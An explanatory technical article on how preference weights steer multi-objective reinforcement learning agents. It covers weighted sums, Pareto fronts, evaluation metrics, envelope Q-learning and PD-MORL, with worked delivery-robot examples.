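# Preference weights in multi-objective reinforcement learning, and how well they let a user control an agent

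## Background: several rewards, one agent and a set of weights

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from several separate rewards instead of one. A delivery robot, for example, might earn one reward for speed and another for safety. The user states how much each reward matters, usually as a set of weights, and the agent should behave accordingly. Many recent systems take the weights as an input, so a user can change them after training and get different behaviour straight away. In practice, the weights sometimes control the agent's behaviour well, but sometimes they have almost no effect on it.

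A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average return, which is the total reward over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Later rewards usually count for less, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less.

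With a single reward, somebody has to combine everything they care about into one number before training starts. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe how engineers usually do this for a dam in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, the standard survey of the field. The engineers put a large penalty on floods, a reward on power output and a penalty on missed irrigation demand. They train the agent, look at what it does, change the numbers and train again until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that engineers try only a handful of combinations this way, and end up making trade-offs that a government should make. The agent's decisions are also hard to explain. A household robot that has smashed a vase can report only that swerving would have lowered its value estimate by 3.451. With separate rewards, it could report that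 swerving would have raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%. A single reward also means retraining the agent whenever users change their minds.

### Vector returns and the weighted sum

The formal model is the multi-objective Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a distribution over starting states, the discount factor γ and a reward function. It departs from the ordinary model in one place: the reward is a vector $\mathbf{r}$ of D numbers, one for each objective. Rewards add up objective by objective, so the average return of a policy π is a vector as well:

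$$\mathbf{v}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{r}_{t}\right]$$

Suppose the delivery robot has just four policies to choose from. Policy A races and returns 10 for speed and 0 for safety, or (10, 0) for short. B returns (7, 6), C returns (0, 10) and D returns (2, 8). These vectors do not line up from worst to best, because A is faster than C and C is safer than A. Something has to settle the trade-off, and that is the job of the weights. They are non-negative numbers that sum to one, and mathematicians call the set of all such weight vectors a simplex:

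$$\Delta^{D} = \left\{\mathbf{w} \in \mathbb{R}^{D} : w_i \ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{D} w_i = 1\right\}$$

With two objectives the simplex is a line segment, so one slider covers it. A scalarisation is any rule that turns a vector of returns into one number. The most common is the weighted sum, and the number it gives a policy under a user's weights is the utility of that policy for that user:

$$u_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}^{\pi} = \sum_{i=1}^{D} w_i\, v_i^{\pi}$$

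A weighted sum of rewards is popular because it is itself an ordinary reward, so once the weights are fixed, standard reinforcement learning algorithms apply. If w is the weight on speed and 1 − w is the weight on safety, the robot's policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Return (speed, safety) | Utility | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 10w | 2.0 | 5.0 | **8.0** |
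| B | (7, 6) | 6 + w | 6.2 | **6.5** | 6.8 |
| C | (0, 10) | 10 − 10w | **8.0** | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| D | (2, 8) | 8 − 6w | 6.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Switching from A to B loses 3 units of speed and gains 6 of safety, which raises the weighted sum when 3w is less than 6(1 − w), that is, when w is below 2/3. Switching from B to C loses 7 units of speed and gains 4 of safety, which raises the sum when w is below 4/11, or about 0.36. So C is best when w is below 4/11, B when w is between 4/11 and 2/3, and A when w is above 2/3.

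The slider is continuous but produces only three behaviours. Moving w from 0.40 to 0.65 changes nothing, but at 0.68 the robot loses its entire safety return. A problem with thousands of possible policies will usually be smoother, though not always by much. Hayes and colleagues drew 30 weight vectors evenly from the simplex for a simulated dam with two objectives, avoiding floods and meeting water demand, and trained one policy for each. The vast majority of the policies had about the same return. A related algorithm that explicitly favoured variety found a much wider spread on the same dam, so policies with other returns did exist.

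### The policy that no weights select

D is never the best policy in the table, but it is not a bad one. A policy π Pareto-dominates another policy π′ if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Equivalently, when the return of π′ is subtracted from that of π on each objective, the smallest difference is at least zero and the largest is positive.

$$\min_{i}\,\left(v_i^{\pi} - v_i^{\pi'}\right) \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{i}\,\left(v_i^{\pi} - v_i^{\pi'}\right) > 0$$

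The Pareto front is the set of returns that no other policy dominates. All four of the robot's returns are on it, D included, since B is less safe than D and C is slower. The convex coverage set is the part of the front that a weighted sum can reach. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, define it, for a front $\mathcal{F}$, as

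$$\mathrm{CCS} = \{\mathbf{v} \in \mathcal{F} : \exists\,\mathbf{w} \in \Delta^{D} \text{ such that } \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v} \ge \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}' \text{ for all } \mathbf{v}' \in \mathcal{F}\}$$

For the robot, it contains A, B and C. D lies in a concave part of the Pareto front. It beats C only when w is above 1/2 and beats B only when w is below 2/7, so no value of w lets it beat both.

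People do want policies like D. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that mines two minerals and has three possible sites: one has only the first mineral, one has only the second, and the third has some of each. The owner may prefer the third because it serves both groups of clients. If that site is poor enough, it won't be the most valuable of the three at any prices for the two minerals.

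Missing D does no harm to a user who cares only about long-run averages and doesn't mind the robot choosing between policies at random. Suppose the robot tosses a biased coin before each delivery and follows B 40% of the time and C 60% of the time. Its average return is (2.8, 8.4), which is higher than D's on both rewards. Roijers and colleagues show that, in general, random mixtures of policies from the convex coverage set can match or beat, on average, anything on the Pareto front.

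But no single delivery returns (2.8, 8.4). Each one returns either (7, 6) or (0, 10). Suppose a user values speed but considers any delivery with a safety return below 8 worthless. If we apply that rule to the average returns, the mixture scores 2.8 and D scores only 2. If we apply it to each delivery, the mixture scores 0, because the B runs are unsafe and the C runs have a speed return of 0, while D still scores 2 (assuming its return is the same on every run). Researchers call the first criterion scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. Early days make up for late ones if the employer is relaxed, but not if the employer fines every late arrival. Both surveys also point out that in medicine, choosing a patient's treatment at random may be unacceptable in the first place.

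The two criteria agree under a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. They differ only under non-linear rules, which are also harder to optimise. For example, Peng, Tian and Fain, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, need a method that keeps track of the time and the reward collected so far.

### Weights and units

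Roijers and colleagues define a weight as the amount that one unit of an objective contributes to the total. The meaning of a weight therefore depends on the unit its objective is measured in, and a weight of 0.5 does not necessarily make that objective half of what matters.

If the robot's safety is measured in units ten times larger, A is still (10, 0), but B becomes (7, 0.6), C becomes (0, 1) and D becomes (2, 0.8). The driving behind each pair of numbers is unchanged, but with equal weights A now scores 5 and B only 3.8, whereas B used to win by 6.5 to 5. A user who believes speed and safety matter equally therefore gets the balanced robot with the old units and the reckless one with the new units. To get B back, the user has to set the weight on speed between 2/37 and 1/6 (roughly 0.05 to 0.17), a range they would be unlikely to guess if they thought of the weights as measures of importance.

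This is not a problem when the units have a public meaning. In the mining example, the weights are prices per kilo, suitably normalised, and *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) gives goods traded on an open market as a natural case for linear weights. A robot's safety reward has no market price, and its designer chooses the unit arbitrarily. Rescaling each objective to the range between its worst and best attainable return helps, but the meaning of the weights then depends on how good the extreme policies are.

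Even with sensible units, outcomes need not change in proportion to the weights. Hayes and colleagues warn that an operator can't expect to double a plant's power output by doubling the weight on power.

### Scoring a set of policies

Since different users want different policies, researchers usually evaluate the whole set of returns that an algorithm can reach. Two scores dominate. Hypervolume is the volume of outcomes that the set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point $\mathbf{z}$ that is worse than everything of interest:

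$$\mathrm{HV}(\mathcal{F}; \mathbf{z}) = \mathrm{Vol}\left(\bigcup_{\mathbf{v}\in\mathcal{F}} [\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{v}]\right)$$

where $[\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{v}]$ is the box with corners at the reference point and at the return. With two objectives the boxes are rectangles. From a reference point of (0, 0), B covers 7 × 6 = 42, D adds a strip of 4, and the total is 46. A and C add nothing, since their rectangles are flat, although between them they are the best choice on about 70% of the slider. Moving the reference point to (−1, −1) raises the total to 67 and gives A and C some credit. D, which no weights select, still adds more than either.

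Expected utility is the average, over many weight vectors, of the best utility available in the set:

$$\mathrm{EU}(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim\Delta^{D}}\left[\max_{\mathbf{v}\in\mathcal{F}} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}\right]$$

If all positions of the slider are equally likely, the robot's set has an expected utility of 7.73. Deleting D leaves this unchanged. Deleting B lowers it only to 7.5, while the hypervolume from (0, 0) falls from 46 to 16. The two measures can also change by very different amounts in real training runs. In one iteration of the dam experiment, the expected utility almost doubled while the hypervolume rose by 30%.

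Hayes and colleagues prefer expected utility because it measures something a user would care about, and that seems right for linear weights. But it assumes that the agent always executes the best policy in its set for the weights it receives, which a learned policy may fail to do.

### Rankings, thresholds and other ways to state a preference

Many people find weights hard to specify. Roijers and colleagues say this is because weights require a judgement about hypothetical trade-offs, which is much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. Their example is a new train line that would spoil a beautiful view. Specifying weights is even harder when the user is a committee.

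The main alternative is to rank the objectives. The agent satisfies the first as well as possible and uses the second only to break ties. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, consider a strict ranking too rigid, because the agent would refuse a large cost saving that carried a minimal risk. They add slack, a fixed amount of the first objective that the agent may give up to improve the second, and let the order depend on the state. Their test case is a car that can drive itself only on main roads. When the driver is alert, travel time comes first, but the car may give up to ten seconds to favour roads where it can drive itself. When the driver is tired, avoiding manual driving comes first.

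In general, no fixed set of weights can represent such a preference. Wray and colleagues prove this with a four-state problem in which the order of two objectives changes from state to state. The right policy is to stay put everywhere. Under a weighted sum, staying put is an optimal choice in two of the states only if the first weight is exactly 1/3, and in the other two only if it is exactly 2/3. Planning with rankings is also not much slower than planning with a weighted sum. On a road map of New York City, their planner took about 16,200 seconds with rankings, against 14,500 for a weighted sum.

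Slack can also select D, which lies in the concave part of the robot's Pareto front. "Speed first, but give up up to 8 units of it for safety" rules out only C, and D is the safest of the remaining three policies. A threshold, such as "as fast as possible with a safety return of at least 8", also selects D if the robot must stick to one policy. Thresholds also let the user specify an outcome, but the user may ask for something unattainable, or set the threshold far below what the agent could have achieved without losing anything on the other objectives.

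Users can also let an algorithm infer their preferences. They can compare pairs of outcomes, describe what they want in ordinary language, or have the algorithm observe their behaviour. *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2023) takes the last approach, for cases where nobody can state the weights in advance. Such methods often still produce a weight vector, and then everything said above about dents and units applies to them too.

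### From a library of policies to one conditioned policy

*Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan and Tadepalli, 2005) presents a method that reuses learned policies to avoid the wasted effort of training again for every new set of weights. There are infinitely many weight vectors, but a small number of policies may cover them well, just as three cover the robot's whole slider. The method stores the policies it has learned. When the weights change, it picks the most suitable stored policy and improves it if necessary. The paper demonstrates this on network routing and a version of Buridan's ass, the philosophical example of a donkey that cannot decide between two piles of food.

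The library worked for problems small enough to fit in a table of states. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019) judged it infeasible for agents that need a neural network, such as those that work from images. According to Hayes and colleagues, Abels and colleagues compared several networks for different weights with one network that generalises across them, and the single network did best when the weights changed in real time. Yang and colleagues, also in 2019, objected that the number of stored policies can grow significantly with the size of the problem. Adding objectives makes this worse, because stepping through the weights in tenths gives 11 combinations for two objectives, 286 for four and 3,003 for six.

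A preference-conditioned policy replaces the library with one network, π(a | s, **w**), which takes the weights as input along with its observation. Training typically draws a new weight vector for each episode and uses it to scalarise that episode's rewards or value estimates, so the network is eventually trained on weights from across the simplex. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* because the best policies for two similar weight vectors often have much in common, and separate training learns the common part twice. The user can also change the weights during an episode. The policy's ability to adjust its behaviour to the weights is called preference adaptation.

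*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still divides the field into methods that train a single conditioned policy and methods that learn a library of policies. One advantage of a library is that, given reliable estimates of each stored policy's returns, a policy can be selected by calculating the weighted sum of those returns and taking the largest. With a conditioned policy, the network has to learn how the weights affect behaviour, and it can learn this badly.

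### Weights as a symbolic interface

De las Heras Molins and colleagues describe the weights as a symbolic interface between a user's intent and an agent's behaviour. A symbolic interface is an input made of meaningful parts that people can read, set and check. Weights such as "speed 0.3, safety 0.7" appear to fit this description, unlike the millions of numbers inside a neural network.

The clearest comparison is with task specifications in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Its formulas combine propositions that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is at the dock", using operators such as ¬ (not), F (eventually), G (always) and U (until). The formula ¬stairs U dock requires the robot to reach the dock eventually and to stay off the stairs until then. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*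 (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy that takes such specifications as input, much as a conditioned policy takes weights. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues prefer formulas to natural language because a formula has a precise meaning, shows the structure of the task and lets a program construct the reward.

These policies can handle formulas that weren't in their training. *LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) trained an agent on 50 specifications in a Minecraft-like world, and the agent satisfied more than 90% of 500 new ones without breaking a safety constraint. But a precise input doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Some methods, such as *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), split a formula into subgoals and pursue each in turn. Jackermeier and colleagues point out that such an agent can be short-sighted. For example, it may reach its first subgoal by entering a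 room that locks behind it, and then be unable to reach the next.

Still, a formula has an advantage over weights, because a program can tell from the record of a run whether it satisfied ¬stairs U dock. No such check exists for equal weights on speed and safety. If the robot's returns are (7, 6), its utility is 6.5, but only someone who knows the other three policies can tell that this was the best available. In a realistic problem, nobody knows all the alternatives. A user can, however, change a weight and see whether the returns move in the right direction. De las Heras Molins and colleagues call this property controllability and argue that the interface is broken if nobody can reliably assess it.

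## One network for every set of weights (envelope Q-learning)

Abels and colleagues built their conditioned network for an agent whose preference weights change while it is learning. In their test problem, Minecart, the agent works from screen images. It steers a cart to several mines, loads two kinds of ore and brings them back to a base to sell. Each ore earns its own reward, fuel is the third objective, and the weights are the day's prices. The possible prices fall into seven regions, each with its own best policy. If fuel is expensive enough, the best policy is to collect nothing.

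The network extends Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. After each step it observes a reward r and a next state s′, and moves its estimate some way towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The target is usually a little better than the old estimate because it contains one real reward. In deep Q-learning, a neural network produces the estimates. The agent saves its steps in a memory called a replay buffer and trains the network on random samples from it.

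The conditioned network takes the weights **w** as an extra input, and each of its estimates is a vector with one number per objective. The target is a vector too:

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s', a^{*}, \mathbf{w}), \qquad a^{*} = \arg\max_{a'} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s', a', \mathbf{w})$$

This is the scalarised update. The weighted sum chooses the next action, and the same weights appear throughout.

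Abels and colleagues train the network on every sampled step twice, once with the current preference weights and once with a past set chosen at random, so that it doesn't forget how to behave under the old ones. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) compares this to hindsight experience replay, in which an agent that missed its goal learns from the attempt as if it had been aiming for the place it reached. When the weights changed rarely but sharply, the agent's average regret (how far its utility fell short of the best possible) was 0.253 when trained with both sets of weights and 0.347 with the current ones alone. A network that didn't receive the weights at all had a regret of 0.324. Adding a second replay buffer, which keeps episodes with varied returns, cut the conditioned network's regret to 0.180. When the weights drifted all the time, its regret was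 0.222, against 0.718 for a library of separate networks that never had long enough to learn.

### Borrowing solutions from other weights

Yang and colleagues split the process into two phases. In the learning phase, the agent trains under randomly drawn weights. In the adaptation phase, the network stops changing, and the agent either receives the weights for a new task or has to discover them. Most later preference-conditioned policies follow this pattern.

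They also changed the update. The scalarised rule looks only at estimates for the weights it is currently training. But a route that the agent discovered under one set of weights is still there under every other set, because the weights affect which actions the agent chooses and not what those actions do. The envelope update therefore searches over other weights as well:

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s', a^{*}, \mathbf{w}^{*}), \qquad (a^{*}, \mathbf{w}^{*}) = \arg\max_{a',\,\mathbf{w}'} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s', a', \mathbf{w}')$$

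The method still scores every candidate with **w**, the weights being trained on, and uses the other weights **w**′ only to generate candidates. It is named after the convex envelope, the outer boundary of the solutions found so far.

Suppose the delivery robot is training on equal weights with γ = 0.9. It has just collected a reward of (1, 1), and it can continue along the road or through a park. It has already found a good route through the park, but only while training on weights of (0.2, 0.8). These are its current estimates for the next state, with their utilities under equal weights:

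| Next action | Estimate with (0.5, 0.5) as input | Utility | Estimate with (0.2, 0.8) as input | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | (10, 0) | 5.0 | (8, 1) | 4.5 |
| Park | (3, 5) | 4.0 | (7, 6) | **6.5** |

The scalarised rule compares 5.0 with 4.0 and picks the road. Its target is (1, 1) + 0.9 × (10, 0) = (10, 1), which has a utility of 5.5. The envelope rule compares all four estimates and picks (7, 6). Its target is (7.3, 6.4), which has a utility of 6.85. The scalarised rule can eventually reach the same target, but it has to relearn the value of the park route step by step under equal weights.

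A wider search is also more likely to pick an overestimated value. If (7, 6) were an overestimate, the envelope update would spread it to other weights. Double Q-learning reduces this risk. In the version in *From Intents to Actions* (2026), the current network picks the action and weights, and a second copy of the network supplies their value. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) applies a related idea to a set of policies the agent has already learned. Its method scores all of them under the user's weights and builds a new policy that does at least as well as any of them.

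### What the convergence proof covers

Imagine applying the envelope update to every state, action and weight vector at once, and call this operation $\mathcal{T}$. Yang and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of estimates by the largest difference in utility:

$$d(\mathbf{Q}, \mathbf{Q}') = \sup_{s,\,a,\,\mathbf{w}} \left|\mathbf{w}\cdot\left(\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w}) - \mathbf{Q}'(s,a,\mathbf{w})\right)\right|$$

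They prove that the update is a contraction, which means that it shrinks this distance by at least a factor of γ:

$$d(\mathcal{T}\mathbf{Q}, \mathcal{T}\mathbf{Q}') \le \gamma\, d(\mathbf{Q}, \mathbf{Q}')$$

The update leaves the utilities of the correct estimates unchanged, and repeating it brings the utilities of any starting estimates closer to those values. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99, 69 rounds are enough to halve it.

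However, d is only a pseudo-metric, because two different sets of estimates can be at distance zero. For example, when the robot's weight on speed is exactly 2/3, the racing policy A and the balanced policy B have the same utility. The proof guarantees the right utility at that setting, but not which of the two policies the robot will follow. Most users would notice the difference, even though the two policies are equally good by their own weights.

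The proof also doesn't guarantee that a neural network will carry out the update accurately. Zhou, Chen and Gu (2020) point out in *Provable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Generative Models* that the theory assumes exact knowledge of how the environment behaves, and unlimited data and time. A real agent trains on samples and searches over a small batch of weights. Yang and colleagues note that if training always gets within ε of the exact update, the final error is at most ε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 that bound is 100ε, and the theory doesn't guarantee that ε is small.

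Later theoretical work covers problems with a finite number of states, where the learner can query a simulator. Zhou and colleagues gave a method that needs data roughly in proportion to the number of objectives, as if it learned each one separately. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, proved that the amount of data needed in the worst case grows only with the logarithm of the number of objectives, and stops growing once that logarithm reaches the number of states. Extra objectives therefore require little extra data in this setting, but they may still be hard for a neural network to learn.

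### Training one network on many weights

Yang and colleagues train the network with two losses. The first is the squared distance between the predicted vector and the target. It keeps predictions close to returns that the agent could really collect, but it is hard to minimise when there are many separate optimal solutions. The second compares only their utilities:

$$L_A = \lVert \mathbf{y} - \mathbf{Q} \rVert^{2}, \qquad L_B = \left|\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}\right|, \qquad L = (1-\lambda)\,L_A + \lambda\,L_B$$

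On its own, the second loss would accept unrealistic predictions, such as (13.7, 0) in the example above, which has the same utility as the target of (7.3, 6.4). So λ starts at 0 and rises to 1 during training. The predictions first become realistic, and then the second loss pulls them towards better utility. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026), which uses envelope Q-learning for traffic signals that can favour public transport, raises λ only to 0.3.

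The agent can also reuse each stored step under any weights, because the weights don't affect the environment. For each step it samples from the replay buffer, the algorithm draws a batch of new weight vectors at random (32 in the dialogue experiment below) and computes a target for each. Yang and colleagues compare this to hindsight experience replay, although the new weights don't depend on what the agent achieved in that episode.

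Choosing the new weights to match what the agent achieved is risky. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks. It did harm in 19 of the 36 combinations and helped in one. In those 19, utility dropped below 90% of its normal level for an average of 69% of weight vectors. They give the example of a one-legged hopper that falls over almost immediately. The trade-off it achieves between speed and energy is little evidence of the one it was aiming for. A blend of one quarter achieved weights and three quarters requested weights brought 16 of the 19 back to normal. Bonin and colleagues conclude that training has to keep covering the whole range of weights, which random draws do automatically.

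### Results in four domains

Yang and colleagues use two new measures where they know the best solutions. The coverage ratio combines precision P (the share of the agent's solutions that are in the convex coverage set) with recall R (the share of the convex coverage set that the agent finds). The adaptation error is the average relative gap between the utility the agent achieves under given weights and the best possible:

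$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad \mathrm{AE} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\left[\frac{\left|u_{\text{agent}}(\mathbf{w}) - u_{\text{best}}(\mathbf{w})\right|}{u_{\text{best}}(\mathbf{w})}\right]$$

For the other two domains they report average utility under random weights. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Domain | Objectives | Measure | Scalarised | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
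| Deep Sea Treasure | 2 | Coverage ratio | 0.989 ± 0.024 | 0.994 ± 0.001 |
| | | Adaptation error (lower is better) | 0.165 ± 0.096 | 0.152 ± 0.006 |
| Fruit Tree, 64 leaves | 6 | Coverage ratio | 0.914 ± 0.044 | 0.987 ± 0.021 |
| | | Adaptation error (lower is better) | 0.016 ± 0.005 | 0.006 ± 0.001 |
| Restaurant dialogue | 2 | Average utility | 2.38 ± 0.22 | 2.65 ± 0.22 |
| Super Mario | 5 | Average utility | 162.7 ± 77.7 | 321.2 ± 146.9 |

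In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine searches a small grid for ten treasures. The more valuable ones are further away, and every move takes time. Other researchers designed the game to show the limits of weighted sums, but Yang and colleagues made its Pareto front convex, so it has no equivalent of the robot's policy D. Both algorithms find nearly all the policies on the front.

Fruit Tree is harder. The agent walks down a binary tree, choosing left or right, and picks a fruit with some amount of each of six nutrients. Every fruit is the best choice under some weights, so a perfect agent has to remember the way to all of them. Coverage gets worse as the tree grows:

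| Fruits | Scalarised coverage | Envelope coverage | Training episodes per fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 156 |
| 64 | 0.914 | 0.987 | 78 |
| 128 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 39 |

Precision is always 1 here, so a coverage ratio of 0.800 means the agent found about 85 of the 128 fruits. But the agent trained for 5,000 episodes on each tree, so it had a quarter as much practice per fruit in the largest tree as in the smallest. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the decline more training would fix.

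It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from the envelope search. Yang and colleagues describe their scalarised baseline as equivalent to the network of Abels and colleagues, but according to their supplement it outputs a single utility per action, whereas Abels and colleagues predict a vector. This difference can affect performance. When Abels and colleagues tried a single-number version on Minecart with drifting prices, its regret was 0.435, against 0.278 for a vector version that drew its training weights in the same way. On Fruit Tree, the envelope method kept its advantage even with only one weight vector per update, when the published rule has no other weights to search. It scored 0.924 on the 64-fruit tree, against 0.625 for the baseline. The vector outputs or the two-part loss probably explain that gap.

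The dialogue agent runs a simulated restaurant hotline for Cambridge. It loses 1 point per turn and earns 20 for completing the user's task, and the weights set how much success matters relative to brevity. Yang and colleagues suggest that someone asking for the weather might put 0.7 on success and 0.3 on brevity, while a driver who needs directions might weight them equally. After 3,000 training dialogues, they tested the agents on 5,000 more with random weights. The envelope agent succeeded 89.5% of the time and the scalarised agent 86.4%, and both averaged 8.08 turns per dialogue.

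They also trained ordinary agents on fixed weights. One, trained with weights of 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on success, had an average utility of 2.53. Its behaviour doesn't depend on the user's weights, yet it beat the scalarised agent and came close to the envelope agent's 2.65, so average utility is weak evidence of control. A better test is to plot the success rate against the user's weight on success. The success rate rose with this weight for both conditioned agents and stayed flat for the fixed agents. The envelope agent had the highest success rate whenever the weight on success was above 0.5.

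For Super Mario, Yang and colleagues built the envelope update into A3C, an algorithm that trains a policy and a value estimate together. The five objectives are moving forward, saving time, staying alive, collecting coins and killing enemies. The envelope agent's average utility was twice the scalarised agent's, but the gap depended on the weights. When only forward movement and time counted, the envelope agent scored 600.9 and the scalarised agent 317.1. When only coins and enemies counted, the scores were 233.3 and 76.7, and with equal weights on all five objectives they were 319.7 and 301.7. The scalarised agent had apparently learned a decent all-round strategy but couldn't adapt it to weights that favoured a few objectives.

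Five runs are few for results this noisy. Yang and colleagues report p < 0.05 for both the dialogue and Mario comparisons, but the published means and deviations give p < 0.05 only in a one-sided test. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since retested the algorithm on harder problems in *GraphAllocBench*.

### Recovering hidden weights from a score

In the harder version of the adaptation phase, nobody tells the agent the weights. It receives only a single reward, such as the amount of protein in the fruit it picked, and has to work out which weights would make it do well. The policy stays fixed and the agent searches over its input. It draws weights from a bell curve on the simplex with mean **μ**, plays an episode with them, and shifts the mean towards weights that scored well:

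$$\max_{\boldsymbol{\mu}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim \mathcal{D}(\boldsymbol{\mu})}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\pi(\cdot\mid\cdot,\mathbf{w})}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]\right]$$

This is much faster than learning a new policy, because the agent only has to find one number per objective. On Fruit Tree, 15 episodes were enough. When only protein counted, the agent put a weight of 0.96 on protein. It was less certain when only vitamins or only minerals counted, but it still put 0.75 on the right nutrient.

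The Mario results, after 100 episodes each, are much less clear. Only one objective counted in each test, so its correct weight was 1. An agent that had learned nothing would put a weight of 0.2 on each objective.

| Objective that counted | Envelope: weight on it | Envelope: largest weight | Scalarised: weight on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving forward | 0.53 | Moving forward | 0.23 |
| Saving time | 0.22 | Staying alive (0.25) | 0.14 |
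| Staying alive | 0.35 | Staying alive | 0.09 |
| Collecting coins | 0.70 | Collecting coins | 0.12 |
| Killing enemies | 0.23 | Collecting coins (0.39) | 0.07 |

The envelope agent identified the right objective in three of five cases, which Yang and colleagues describe too generously as good alignment. The scalarised agent didn't identify it in any.

The paper gives two reasons why the recovered weights are imprecise. The network matches behaviour to weights imperfectly, and even with a perfect match, nearby weights can produce the same returns. The delivery robot behaves identically at every speed weight from 0.40 to 0.65, so scores can't distinguish the true weight from the others in that range. This doesn't affect how well the agent acts, because any weight in the range selects the right policy, but it matters if someone wants to read the recovered weights as a description of what a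 user values. The method also needs a numerical score after every episode, which people rarely provide, and later systems infer weights from people's choices instead.

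## Making returns follow the direction of the weights (PD-MORL and PCRL)

Envelope Q-learning scores every available action and takes the best. This is easy for a submarine with four moves, but a walking robot controls its joints with torques, and a torque can take any value in a range. Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras (2022), in *PD-MORL*, extended the single conditioned network to simulated robots of this kind. They built on TD3, a standard algorithm that trains an actor, which outputs an action, alongside a critic, which estimates the return. With several objectives, both networks receive the weights and the critic outputs a vector. Before PD-MORL's own additions, the two losses are

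$$L_{\text{critic}} = \lVert \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s', \pi(s',\mathbf{w}), \mathbf{w}) - \mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w}) \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{actor}} = -\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s, \pi(s,\mathbf{w}), \mathbf{w})$$

TD3 is off-policy, so it can learn from stored steps collected by any policy. Like envelope Q-learning, PD-MORL pairs each stored step with several randomly drawn weight vectors. It also splits the range of weights among parallel processes, each collecting data for its own part. Otherwise the data would contain too many steps from energy-saving policies, because a robot that saves energy moves slowly, rarely falls and so produces longer episodes than one that runs.

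### Rewarding a small angle

Basaklar and colleagues noticed that an agent's return estimates tend to point in roughly the same direction as its weights. They turned this observation into a training signal using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

$$\cos(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

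In the version for discrete actions, the update multiplies the weighted sum by the cosine and picks the next action with the highest product:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a'}\ \cos\left(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{Q}(s',a',\mathbf{w})\right)\cdot\left(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s',a',\mathbf{w})\right)$$

In the TD3 version, the angle between the two vectors enters both losses instead.

In the paper's example, one objective runs from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 10, and the user gives the first a weight of 0.9. One action is worth (0.9, 1) and the other (0.1, 10). The second action has the higher weighted sum, 1.09 to 0.91, because the second objective has a larger scale. The cosines are 0.75 and 0.12, so after multiplying each sum by its cosine, the first action scores higher, 0.68 to 0.13. Dividing the second objective by 10 would have had the same effect, so in this example the cosine mostly makes up for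 badly chosen units.

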